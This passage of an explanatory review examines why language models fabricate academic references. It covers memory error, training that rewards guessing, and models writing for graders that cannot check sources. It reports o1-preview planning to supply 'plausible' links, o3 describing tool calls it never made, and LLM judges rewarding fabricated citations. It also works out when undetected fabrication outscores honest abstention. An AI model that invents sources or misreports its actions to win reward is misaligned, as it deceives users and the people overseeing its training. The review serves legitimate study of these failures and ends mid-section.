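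Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, while co-authors and journal names remained mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text but rarely give the other details outside a reference list. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this, as their models got full author lists wrong more often than any other field.

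A model can get a reference wrong even when the paper is famous. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The authors and journal match a real article with 19,612 citations, but that article doesn't have this subtitle. Goodfellow has two famous papers with nearly identical titles, and other people have written surveys of the subject. Niimi suggests that the model blended these records.

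Niimi's correlation concerns wrong details in real papers, so it is only indirect evidence about fabrication. Naser's comparison of ten models is more direct. Titles given by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. Models trained on overlapping text should recall many of the same real papers, but they are unlikely to invent the same fake ones.

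The larger model also had a lower fabrication rate in both families where Naser could compare sizes. Llama 4 Scout's rate was 16 percentage points higher than the larger Maverick's, and GPT-5-nano's was 12 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. The looser matching rule shrinks these gaps but doesn't remove them. This pattern would be expected if larger models can store more references, although it comes from only two pairs.

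The real papers that models cite are unusually popular. In Naser's audit, their median citation counts ranged from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. This partly reflects the memory effect, because the medians include only references that passed the check. If a model recalls famous papers more accurately, they will be overrepresented among those references, even if the model attempted to cite obscure papers just as often.

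Models cite older papers too, at least in some contexts. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the citations of six models with those of human authors. For five of the six, the age gap was widest in passages that contrast a paper with earlier work. In those passages, the papers Gemini 2.0 Flash cited were about three years older than the ones people cited. Older papers have had more time to accumulate mentions, so this pattern also fits memory error, but a model might instead choose them because they seem safe or authoritative.

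### Can a model tell that a reference is invented?

Memory error would be a more complete explanation if models couldn't tell invented references from remembered ones. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tested this by questioning models about paper titles those models had generated. They asked ten times whether each paper existed and counted how often the model answered yes. They also asked who wrote it, in three separate sessions, and measured how well the answers agreed. The idea came from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories.

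For GPT-4, both methods ranked a real title above an invented one almost nine times in ten (AUC 0.887 for the best direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one). Smaller models generally did worse. The indirect method also tended to fail when an invented title resembled a famous one. For example, GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

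Agrawal and colleagues took this as a sign that the fault may lie in how models generate text, not in their training or what they represent. That inference seems too quick, because recognizing a title is easier than recalling one. The model answers the questions with the complete title in front of it, and it may have had no comparable signal when it had generated only the first few words.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal inside Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature was active almost only for players, films, cities and songs the model knew facts about, and another for those it did not know.

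Changing these features changed how the model answered. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it refused to answer nearly all of them. When they removed the feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, so pretraining alone seems to have produced some representation of what the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that later training made refusals depend on this representation.

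They did not test references, where recognizing a name may not be enough. A model can recognize suspension bridges, or a well-known engineer, and still be unable to recall a fourth paper on cable corrosion. If the familiar topic activates the "known" feature, that feature could be misleading in exactly the cases where models invent papers.

Chen and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which parts of a reference were wrong. On Qwen2.5-32B, the probes scored AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92. But a probe trained on one field, such as titles, did little better than chance on the others. The results therefore give no evidence that the model has a single internal signal for invented references.

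The probes may also have picked up something simpler than knowledge. Naser's classifier did about as well using only the text of references, and a probe could use the same cues. The probe for the year worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, before much processing has happened, which supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues also fed finished references back through the model, so they measured what it could detect after a reference was written.

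Chen and colleagues then changed the activity of neurons that predicted errors. Switching off 224 neurons linked to false titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Making the title neurons four times as active cut the share to 4.7%, but it also reduced accuracy in every other field to below 11%, so part of the drop may reflect general damage. Switching off the neurons linked to errors in author lists also improved accuracy, but doing the same for years and venues made those fields slightly less accurate. With only about 100 references in each condition, the evidence that specific neurons cause fabrication is suggestive at best.

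*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer draws on strong associations, the activity overlaps with that for real facts, which makes the two hard for detectors to separate. On this view, a random title by unknown authors should be fairly easy to catch, but the invented Hillier and Lieberman book should be hard because the model associates those authors with that subject.

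### Why write it down anyway?

Models thus seem to have a partial and unreliable signal that a reference is invented. Memory error can explain some of their failure to act on it, since the signal may be too weak or may come only after the model has written the title. Neither reason explains why the model then gives the reference without a caveat. It could still add that it isn't sure the paper exists, and a reasoning model could question itself about a draft reference before answering, much as Agrawal and colleagues questioned the models they tested.

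Allowing a model to leave gaps doesn't always prevent fabrication, either. Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, yet 85 of the 100 references were invented or had wrong details. The model may have been unable to tell when it was unsure about those fields, or it may have learned to fill them in regardless. We can't tell which from the references alone.

The results from Gemma 2 suggest that how a model responds to uncertainty depends heavily on later training. Its developers included examples of refusals in that training to reduce hallucinations, and the chat model came to refuse some questions about unfamiliar names. Training that favoured complete lists could have taught a model with the same memory and uncertainty to invent a fifth paper when asked for five.

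## What would training reward if the grader could not look up the source?

A grader that cannot tell an invented paper from a real one has to score both the same. A list of three real papers and two invented ones then scores as high as a list of five real ones, and probably higher than three real papers and an admission that the model knows no others. How strongly training favours invention depends on the score for that admission, the penalty when the grader catches an invented paper, and how often it catches one.

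### Why a guess beats a blank

Kalai and colleagues use the analogy of an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even with web search, the model still gains by guessing when a search fails to settle the question.

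Binary grading is very common. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, replies that don't help the user meaningfully get 3–4, while fair replies with faults such as hallucinations get 5–6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with made-up content.

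In a plain-language summary, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of one twentieth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. If each wrong answer lost c points, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher when 22 − 26c > 24 − 75c, or when c is above 2/49 (about 0.04).

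However, benchmark scores are not training rewards. According to the summary, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but they motivate developers to build models that guess. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, goes further in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues. According to the talk's published summary, training after pretraining penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That may be true of many training runs, but developers rarely publish their reward schemes.

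The behaviour of trained models gives mixed support. OpenAI's (2024) system card for the o1 models reports results for o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with large-scale RL. On questions whose correct answer was "unknown" because the text did not settle the matter, the older GPT-4o got 97% right and o1-preview only 63%. But on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's correct and wrong answers add up to 99%, while o1-preview's add up to 86%. If the rest are abstentions, o1-preview abstained more often than GPT-4o there. RL evidently doesn't always push a model towards guessing, so its effect depends on how answers are scored.

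### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2. Setting t to 0 brings back binary grading.

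Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and earlier hallucination tests did too. The proposal differs in giving the model the threshold, because if the penalty were hidden, a bold model might do best under one threshold and a cautious model under another. It also adds the penalty to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence.

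The scheme assumes that the grader knows which answers are wrong. A grader that cannot look up references will penalize only the fabricated ones it happens to catch.

### When does inventing a reference pay?

The same reasoning can be extended to a grader that misses some inventions. Suppose a complete-looking answer earns 1 point if the grader finds nothing wrong with it. A detected invention costs c points, so the answer scores −c, and abstention earns a. If the grader detects the invention with probability d, inventing earns on average

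(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−c) = 1 − d(1 + c)

This is more than a whenever

d < (1 − a)/(1 + c)

With a = 0.3 and c = 1, the break-even point is 0.7/2, or 35%. A grader that catches fewer than 35% of invented references rewards inventing them, even though it deducts a full point for each one it catches.

The break-even point moves a lot with the scoring:

| Abstention earns | No penalty (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
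|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 17.5% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The top left cell is binary grading, under which inventing a citation scores better on average than abstaining unless the grader catches every fabrication. Developers can lower the catch rate needed to remove this advantage by raising the penalty for fabrication or giving more credit for abstention. Too much credit for abstention, such as 0.8, may lead a model to stop trying to recall papers it does know.

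The table does not cover WildBench's rubric. Suppose an answer with invented sources gets 9 out of 10 if the grader misses them and 5.5 if it catches them, while "I don't know" gets 3.5. Inventing sources then scores higher than abstaining even if the grader catches every invention. The 9 is an assumption, and an actual grader might treat invented sources more harshly than the rubric suggests.

A model that guesses a reference will sometimes be right. Let q be the chance that the guessed paper exists and s the chance that the grader catches it if it doesn't. The chance of a detected invention is then (1 − q)s, and guessing pays when

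(1 − q)s < (1 − a)/(1 + c)

For a perfect grader (s = 1), no credit for abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t), this reduces to q > t, Kalai and colleagues' rule. The rule no longer holds with a weaker grader. At a threshold of 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.25. If the grader catches only a quarter of inventions, the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.25, so even a guess with no chance of being right loses nothing on average. Restoring the intended threshold would take a penalty of 15 instead of 3.

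Training is more likely to reward honesty when the request is for several papers. In the bridge-cable example, suppose three real papers and an admission score 0.6, and a detected invention still scores −1. Adding two invented papers raises the expected score only if the grader catches at least one of them less than 20% of the time. A grader that looked up one of the five titles at random would pick an invented one 40% of the time. Very light checking could therefore discourage invention, provided that the grader can search and the penalty applies to the whole answer.

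But a grader that judges by appearance might catch each invented title only 10% of the time. It would then catch at least one of the two 19% of the time, and inventing them would barely increase the expected reward. These figures are illustrative because nobody outside the companies knows the values of a and c for a commercial model, and they may vary by type of request.

### Sahil's hypothesis about o1

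In September 2024 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described a way that training could have produced invented links in o1. He credited the idea to a discussion with Sahil, and was responding to a published reasoning trace in which o1-preview planned to supply "plausible" links. The hypothesis has five steps:

1. OpenAI trained o1 on a lot of artificially generated data.
2. That data contained invented links.
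3. An AI grader, perhaps alongside human ones, scored answers by how good they looked and had no internet access to check the links.
4. The grader did not see the reasoning trace. If it had, it would have disliked the plan to make links up.
5. No other part of the training signal punished the result.

Demski concluded that o1 had been rewarded for plausible answers instead of correct ones, and had learned to reason explicitly about exploiting the difference.

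There is some public evidence that OpenAI used synthetic data. Its system card mentions "custom datasets developed in-house" without explaining how the company made them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a safety training method in which the company automatically generated training data from its written safety rules. We therefore know that OpenAI used synthetic data for safety training, but not whether it did so for requests for references.

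The claim that this data contained invented links is conjecture, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on it. A model trained entirely on real links can still invent links. Invented links in the training examples would strengthen the habit, but a grader could reward it even if the examples contained none.

*Deliberative alignment* describes a reward model with access to OpenAI's safety policies, so an AI grader did score some answers. OpenAI has not disclosed what scored the answers to requests for references, or whether that grader could search the web. The hypothesis's most important assumption, that the grader had no internet access, is therefore still a guess.

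There is better evidence that the grader ignored the reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it said it wanted to monitor reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. For this to work, it wrote, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". A grader that marked answers down for plans in the trace would go against that policy, though the announcement doesn't state outright that graders never saw the traces. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a similar decision to put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of two later models.

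It is also conjecture that nothing else in training punished invented references. The hallucination tests in the o1 system card cover short factual questions, birthdays and open-ended requests such as biographies. None specifically measures invented references, so OpenAI could have overlooked the problem, but it could also have penalized them in training without publishing a test.

In the o1 system card, OpenAI wrote that deceptive behaviour could plausibly emerge from reward hacking during RL on human feedback, for example if training for user satisfaction led to inaccurate answers. OpenAI presented this as a general possibility and did not say that it had happened to o1.

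Demski suggested testing the hypothesis on other tasks where a grader would struggle to tell a good-looking answer from a correct one, such as advanced mathematics. He asked o1 to prove a statement and, in a separate conversation, to prove the opposite, and it supplied a "proof" each time. As he recognized, this is weak support, since a model that is simply bad at proofs could do the same.

The five steps explain only why invented links might have scored well. They could all be true of a model that never represents anything about its grader. Demski goes further and concludes that the model accounts for the difference between plausible and correct when it plans. In the terms used here, the steps describe rewarded guessing, and the conclusion comes close to describing writing for the grader.

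### How reward can work without the model thinking about it

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to have information about where its scores came from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a widely used method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

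Suppose a model writes four answers to the request about bridge cables. Three contain invented papers, and in the fourth the model admits that it cannot supply a full list. As before, the admission scores 0.3, an undetected invention scores 1, and a detected one scores −1.

| Inventions the grader catches | Average score | Honest answer compared with average | Effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
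| 0 of 3 | 0.825 | 0.525 below | Strongly discouraged |
| 1 of 3 | 0.325 | 0.025 below | Almost none |
| 2 of 3 | −0.175 | 0.475 above | Encouraged |

The middle row is close to the 35% break-even point. The calculation doesn't use the model's beliefs, so if the grader catches none of the invented papers, the algorithm makes those three answers more likely whether the model mistook the papers for real ones, guessed, or deliberately made them up.

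If all four answers contain undetected inventions, they all score 1. Each score equals the average, so the comparison produces no update, and the model keeps whatever tendency to invent references it had from pretraining and fine-tuning. Invented references after RL therefore don't prove that RL rewarded inventing them, since the grading may only have failed to discourage it.

When a reasoning model's answer scores well, training can also reinforce the reasoning that came before it. If that reasoning included a decision to list plausible titles, similar decisions would become more common. The model could learn this as a routine for handling such requests, much as it learns to check its arithmetic, without representing why the routine scores well.

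The research organization Transluce found that o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, described taking actions that it had not taken. A similar process might explain this. *OpenAI's o3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, speculates that training rewarded successful tool calls, such as running a program, and that the checking software sometimes accepted a fake call as real. After a few such rewards, the model would keep making fake calls. This is a guess about one company's training, but it assumes only that the grader made occasional errors and that training reinforced whatever scored well.

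### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict that models will invent references, so fabrication rates alone cannot distinguish between them. Base models invent references, which is evidence for memory error, but later training could still have made fabrication more common. Measuring that increase would require comparing a base model with its trained version when both are allowed to decline, but base models seldom decline anything.

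Telling the model in the prompt that it may abstain is also a less decisive test than it seems. Under the rewarded-guessing explanation, this permission should help if training included similar prompts and rewarded abstaining on them. Otherwise, the model may keep supplying a citation wherever one is expected. Under the explanation that the model writes for the grader, the permission should help to the extent that it changes what the model represents as acceptable.

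A better test is to change what the model is told about checking, without training it further. A model that writes for the grader should invent fewer citations when told that the grader has a bibliographic database, while a model that has only learned a habit of guessing should behave much the same. The test could use two prompts that demand the same accuracy and differ only in whether they say the grader can look up titles. If the warning also asked for more care, the model might respond to that request and ignore the information about the grader.

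Training could confound even this test. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a scoring rule in the prompt and having models adjust their guessing to it. A model trained this way would learn, for good reason, to respond to information about its grader. It might then invent less when told about a database, even if beliefs about graders had nothing to do with why it invented sources in the first place.

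Reasoning traces could provide more direct evidence. In tests unrelated to references, OpenAI has found traces in which a model reasons explicitly about maximizing its reward. A similar remark just before an invented citation would support the view that the model was writing for the grader. The absence of such a remark would be only weak evidence against that view, since traces are incomplete.

| | Memory error | Rewarded guessing | Writing for the grader |
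|---|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | Invent references, especially to obscure papers | Lack the extra push towards guessing that later rewards can add | Show no effect learned from a grader's scores |
| **Prompts that permit abstention** | Help only where the model can tell that its memory has failed | Help if training paid for abstention after similar prompts | Help if the model takes them to mean that the grader will accept abstention |
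| **Graders that can check** | Cannot restore a forgotten paper, but can train the model to use any signal of doubt | Reduce invention through further training; a mere mention of checking does little | Reduce invention as soon as the model learns that they can check |
| **Reasoning traces** | Present invented titles as if remembered | May express doubt and then guess, with no mention of scoring | May mention what the grader will accept or cannot check |

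## Do graders notice invented references?

Graders often notice references that look wrong, but the available tests suggest they are much worse at noticing plausible ones that do not exist. The reward-based explanations depend on this weakness. In the earlier example, where an admission scored 0.3 and a detected invention scored −1, inventing scored higher on average unless the grader caught at least 35% of inventions. No major developer appears to have published that catch rate for a grader it used in training, so the evidence comes from public models acting as judges and from people who check papers before publication.

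### What judges like about citations

Hou and colleagues took their pairs of scientific answers from two collections. SciArena supplied 12,249 pairs, written by 23 models and judged by 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied 169 pairs, all comparing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash and judged by PhD-level annotators. Only the human judges could open the cited sources, but the four LLM judges were still instructed to consider "appropriate use of citations". Three of the LLM judges were general models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained as a reward model.

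A vote for one answer doesn't reveal the reason for it. Hou and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that estimated how each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning when the other measured features stayed the same. One feature was citation diversity, defined as

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one source five times scores 0, while one that cites five sources once each scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

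The table gives the SciArena results. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
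| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) |

All four LLM judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did. On ResearchQA, however, the effect was largest for people, at 11.7 points, compared with 8.8 for Gemma and 7.8 for Llama. There was no clear effect for Qwen or Skywork.

If a judge cannot open the sources, an invented one adds as much to the diversity score as a real one. Adding two invented papers to a list of three real ones raises that score from 1.6 to 2.3. It also raises the number of citations, which Skywork strongly penalized, so padding a list would not raise the score from every judge.

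People and LLM judges also differed over mismatches between the text and the reference list. Some ResearchQA answers contained a numbered citation with no entry in the list, or an entry that the text never cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in such mismatches made people 10.1 points less likely to choose an answer. The LLM judges showed no comparable penalty. Llama's estimate was almost exactly zero, and Gemma's was −2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.0 to +1.3. The interval is wide because there were only 169 pairs.

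Graders can see that an entry is missing without opening any source, so the LLM judges seem to have given little weight to a fault they could have seen. For the same reason, the penalty from human graders doesn't show that they looked anything up.

Hou and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. Answers with diverse citations may also be better in ways the regression didn't measure. The models also wrote their answers from retrieved documents, so most of the references were probably real.

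### Faults planted in a reference list

Hou and colleagues got better evidence of cause and effect by damaging reference lists in an experiment. For each ResearchQA pair, they picked one answer at random, left its text alone and altered its list in one of four ways. They scrambled the words in each title, replaced the years with future ones, replaced the years with wrong past ones, or swapped the links so that titles no longer matched their web addresses.

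The first three changes lowered the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

A swapped link is the closest of the four to an invented reference because detecting it usually takes a lookup or a good memory, whereas anyone can see that a scrambled title is nonsense. It is still not very close, since the titles and links were both left intact. Hou and colleagues did not test well-formed references to papers that never existed.

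All four judges penalized wrong past years more heavily than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. This is surprising, because a judge that was considering whether a paper could exist should object most to one from the future. It may be because models often don't know today's date, or because the random past years made the sources look old. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that LLM judges preferred answers labelled as from 2025 over those labelled as from 1950. Hou and colleagues found no clear preference for newer sources in SciArena, but about half the citations there dated from 2023 or later, so the judges rarely had to choose between new and very old ones. It remains unclear how far the judges rely on whether a citation is valid.

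We can use these drops to estimate roughly how often the judges caught the planted faults. An answer picked at random wins half of its comparisons on average, so if judges always reject an answer when they notice its fault, the catch rate is twice the drop in win rate. On this assumption, the judges caught 4–8% of the swapped links and 12–40% of the other faults. The first range is far below the 35% break-even point, and most of the second is also below it.

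A real judge may notice a fault and forgive it, so these figures could understate what judges detect. But a fault affects training only if the judge lowers the score for it.

### Can a fake source make a wrong answer win?

**Authority bias** is researchers' term for the tendency to trust a claim because of its supposed source. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, developed an early test for it in LLM judges. They had a model add a made-up book citation to the weaker of two answers, then checked whether six judges kept their original choices across 150 pairs. In their illustration, an answer wrongly states that 3.11 is larger than 3.8 and cites page 143 of a book that does not exist. They cite another 2024 study, by Guiming Chen and colleagues, as showing that fabricated citations can disrupt a judge's accuracy.

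In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried and failed to exploit this bias. They added references to a small model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark where an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Appending references on the general subject cut the model's score by 49%. When they instead spread five to seven references through each answer, and matched them more closely, the score fell by 48%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, often gave "unnecessary" citations as its reason for marking an answer down.

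This result contradicts the earlier ones less than it seems to, because the appended references were genuine. Their fault was that the answers didn't need them, which is apparent from the text. In another test with the same judge, Feuer and colleagues made one important fact in each answer wrong, and the score fell by only 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. This judge evidently penalized clutter and rudeness more than a false statement.

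More recently, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They had a model rewrite the wrong answers with fabricated citations and scholarly language, and the correct ones as plain, casual statements. One wrong answer cited "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. Judges then had to pick the correct answer.

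| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning | Fake citations, after reviewing its verdict | Confident wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

Gemma did about as well as chance. The last column comes from a separate test, also built from TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant. The judges did far better on that test, so ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain most of their errors with fake citations. But Yin and colleagues changed both answers in each pair, so part of the effect may come from the casual style of the correct ones.

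Some of the test items are also debatable. One asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. The answer marked wrong says that Wakefield documented a link with vaccination. The paper was real, though later retracted, and it did claim to show that link.

The warning in the third column was a short passage in the prompt telling the judge that fake citations do not make an answer more correct. It helped all three judges. Having a judge review its own verdict helped less. Claude first got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong, and the review corrected 28 of them, compared with 62 for the warning. Yin and colleagues report that when the review failed, the model had typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but approved the verdict anyway because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. So a grader can notice an invented source and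 still reward the answer that contains it.

A developer who checks a judge only by reading its explanations may not discover the problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, judges most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those labelled as coming from an ordinary person, a language model and an unknown source. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

Citations can also make a model less likely to accept a true claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, tests how models respond to claims, not how they grade other models' answers. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations also raised it in six of the seven models.

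Khurana and colleagues interpret these errors as the effect of pressure from authority. This seems doubtful, because a model that deferred to sources should accept a true claim more readily when it cites one. Three of the models (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini) also made fewer errors on false claims that had fabricated citations, so they seem to have become more sceptical of any claim with a citation. The prestige of the supposed journal made no consistent difference to any model.

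A small model, Qwen3-8B, was used to judge which responses were wrong. It had the correct label for each claim but could not look up the source, so it may have counted some justified complaints about a fake source as errors.

### Asking a judge whether a reference exists

In the tests described so far, the judges had to choose an answer or assess a claim, and could treat the references as secondary. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models directly whether a reference was valid. Each model saw 100 references from published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, one at a time.

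The models were right only 38% of the time on average. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%.

These scores are oddly low, since random guessing would give 50%. Taken at face value, they mean the models accepted 54% of the invalid references and only 30% of the valid ones. The sample may have been unusually misleading, because Xu and colleagues' invalid category includes real papers cited under the wrong title. Some errors may also have been answers that the software could not read, and the models' web search may not have worked properly, as in Xu and colleagues' main test. The result is a reason not to trust an untested model to check references, but it is weak evidence about how well a model could do it.

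Other results suggest that a grader without a database could do considerably better. Agrawal and colleagues distinguished real titles from invented ones fairly well by questioning GPT-4 about titles it had generated. Naser's classifier, which uses only the text of a reference, had an AUC of 0.834 on references from models it had not been trained on.

If the classifier's scores for real and invented references follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real references would catch about 39% of invented ones, just above the 35% break-even point for training. The true figure for outright inventions could differ, because many references that Naser labelled as hallucinated were real papers with wrong details. A model trained against this classifier might also learn to copy features that make a reference look real, such as "et al.", instead of citing real papers.

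### What moderators and reviewers let through

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants invented references in answers and measures how often paid raters catch them. The best evidence on whether people notice them comes from academic publishing, where invented references have passed several rounds of checking.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three servers for preprints and working papers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research. Some real works are always hard to find, so Zhao and colleagues measured the share of titles that went unmatched before chatbots became common and counted only the excess over that baseline.

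Zhao and colleagues estimate that authors included 146,932 invented references in these collections in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued to the end of the year. They call the figure conservative, partly because they count only references whose titles do not exist. By August 2025, the excess over the baseline was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Using a baseline gives some protection against the kind of software error that led İlter to withdraw his first estimate, provided such errors stayed equally common over time.

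arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found a much higher rate of invented references in them, at 2.2% by August 2025. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists. They probably stopped most of the other 21.2% by rejecting papers that had other problems.

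Journals did little better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may make editors and reviewers look too lenient, since some unmatched references are obscure real works that belong in the paper. On the other hand, authors may have removed some of the other 14.7% unprompted by a reviewer. More prestigious journals were not reliably better, as rates showed no clear trend with a journal's impact except at the very top and bottom.

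A second audit found the same rise but far fewer cases. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published it as a letter in *The Lancet*, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

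Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, about twice what Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. Much of the gap probably comes from their different methods. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues started from the identifier attached to each reference, then used several filters to remove false alarms. They may therefore have missed invented references that had no identifier. The true total is quite uncertain, but both groups date the sharp increase to around mid-2024.

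Topaz and colleagues also say the fakes are hard to spot because they fitted the citing paper's narrow topic, had the correct format and named real researchers. One journal published a 2025 article on a surgical technique in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were made up.

Experts in AI miss invented references too. GPTZero, which makes detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*.

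A survey by Xu and colleagues suggests why this happens. Of the 30 researchers who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among all 94 respondents, 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with an error Xu and colleagues found in published papers. Sixteen papers cited a real method, AugMix, under the same wrong title, which a quick look at the original paper would have exposed. The wrong title probably came from a citation button on a conference website.

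### How far reviewers resemble paid raters

Academic reviewers are only a rough stand-in for the people who rate a model's answers during training. Raters should be more likely to catch an invented paper, because they are paid to judge an answer that may contain only five references, and they may have instructions to check them. Reviewers are volunteers who judge the methods and originality of a long paper, and they usually assume that its authors have read what they cite.

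Raters also see references that nobody has filtered, whereas a paper's authors can remove anything that looks wrong before a reviewer sees it. Invented references are also rare in submitted papers, so a reviewer who checks two or three will probably find nothing wrong. In the tests of models working from memory, often a third or more of the references failed the check, so a rater who looked up a few would soon find a fake.

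But reviewers know their field, and may notice that they have never heard of a supposed landmark paper. A rater working outside their specialty, perhaps with only a few minutes for each comparison, has to rely mostly on how the reference looks. Developers seldom publish their instructions to raters or the time they allow, so we can't tell which of these differences matters most.

The human judges in SciArena and ResearchQA resemble training raters more closely, since they compared pairs of answers and could open the sources. Their votes show that they disliked mismatched citations, but not how often they opened a source or whether they would have rejected an answer that cited a well-formed but invented paper. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may take shortcuts when assessing citations, and recommend clearer instructions and tools that show raters the relevant passages.

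### What is unknown about developers' own graders

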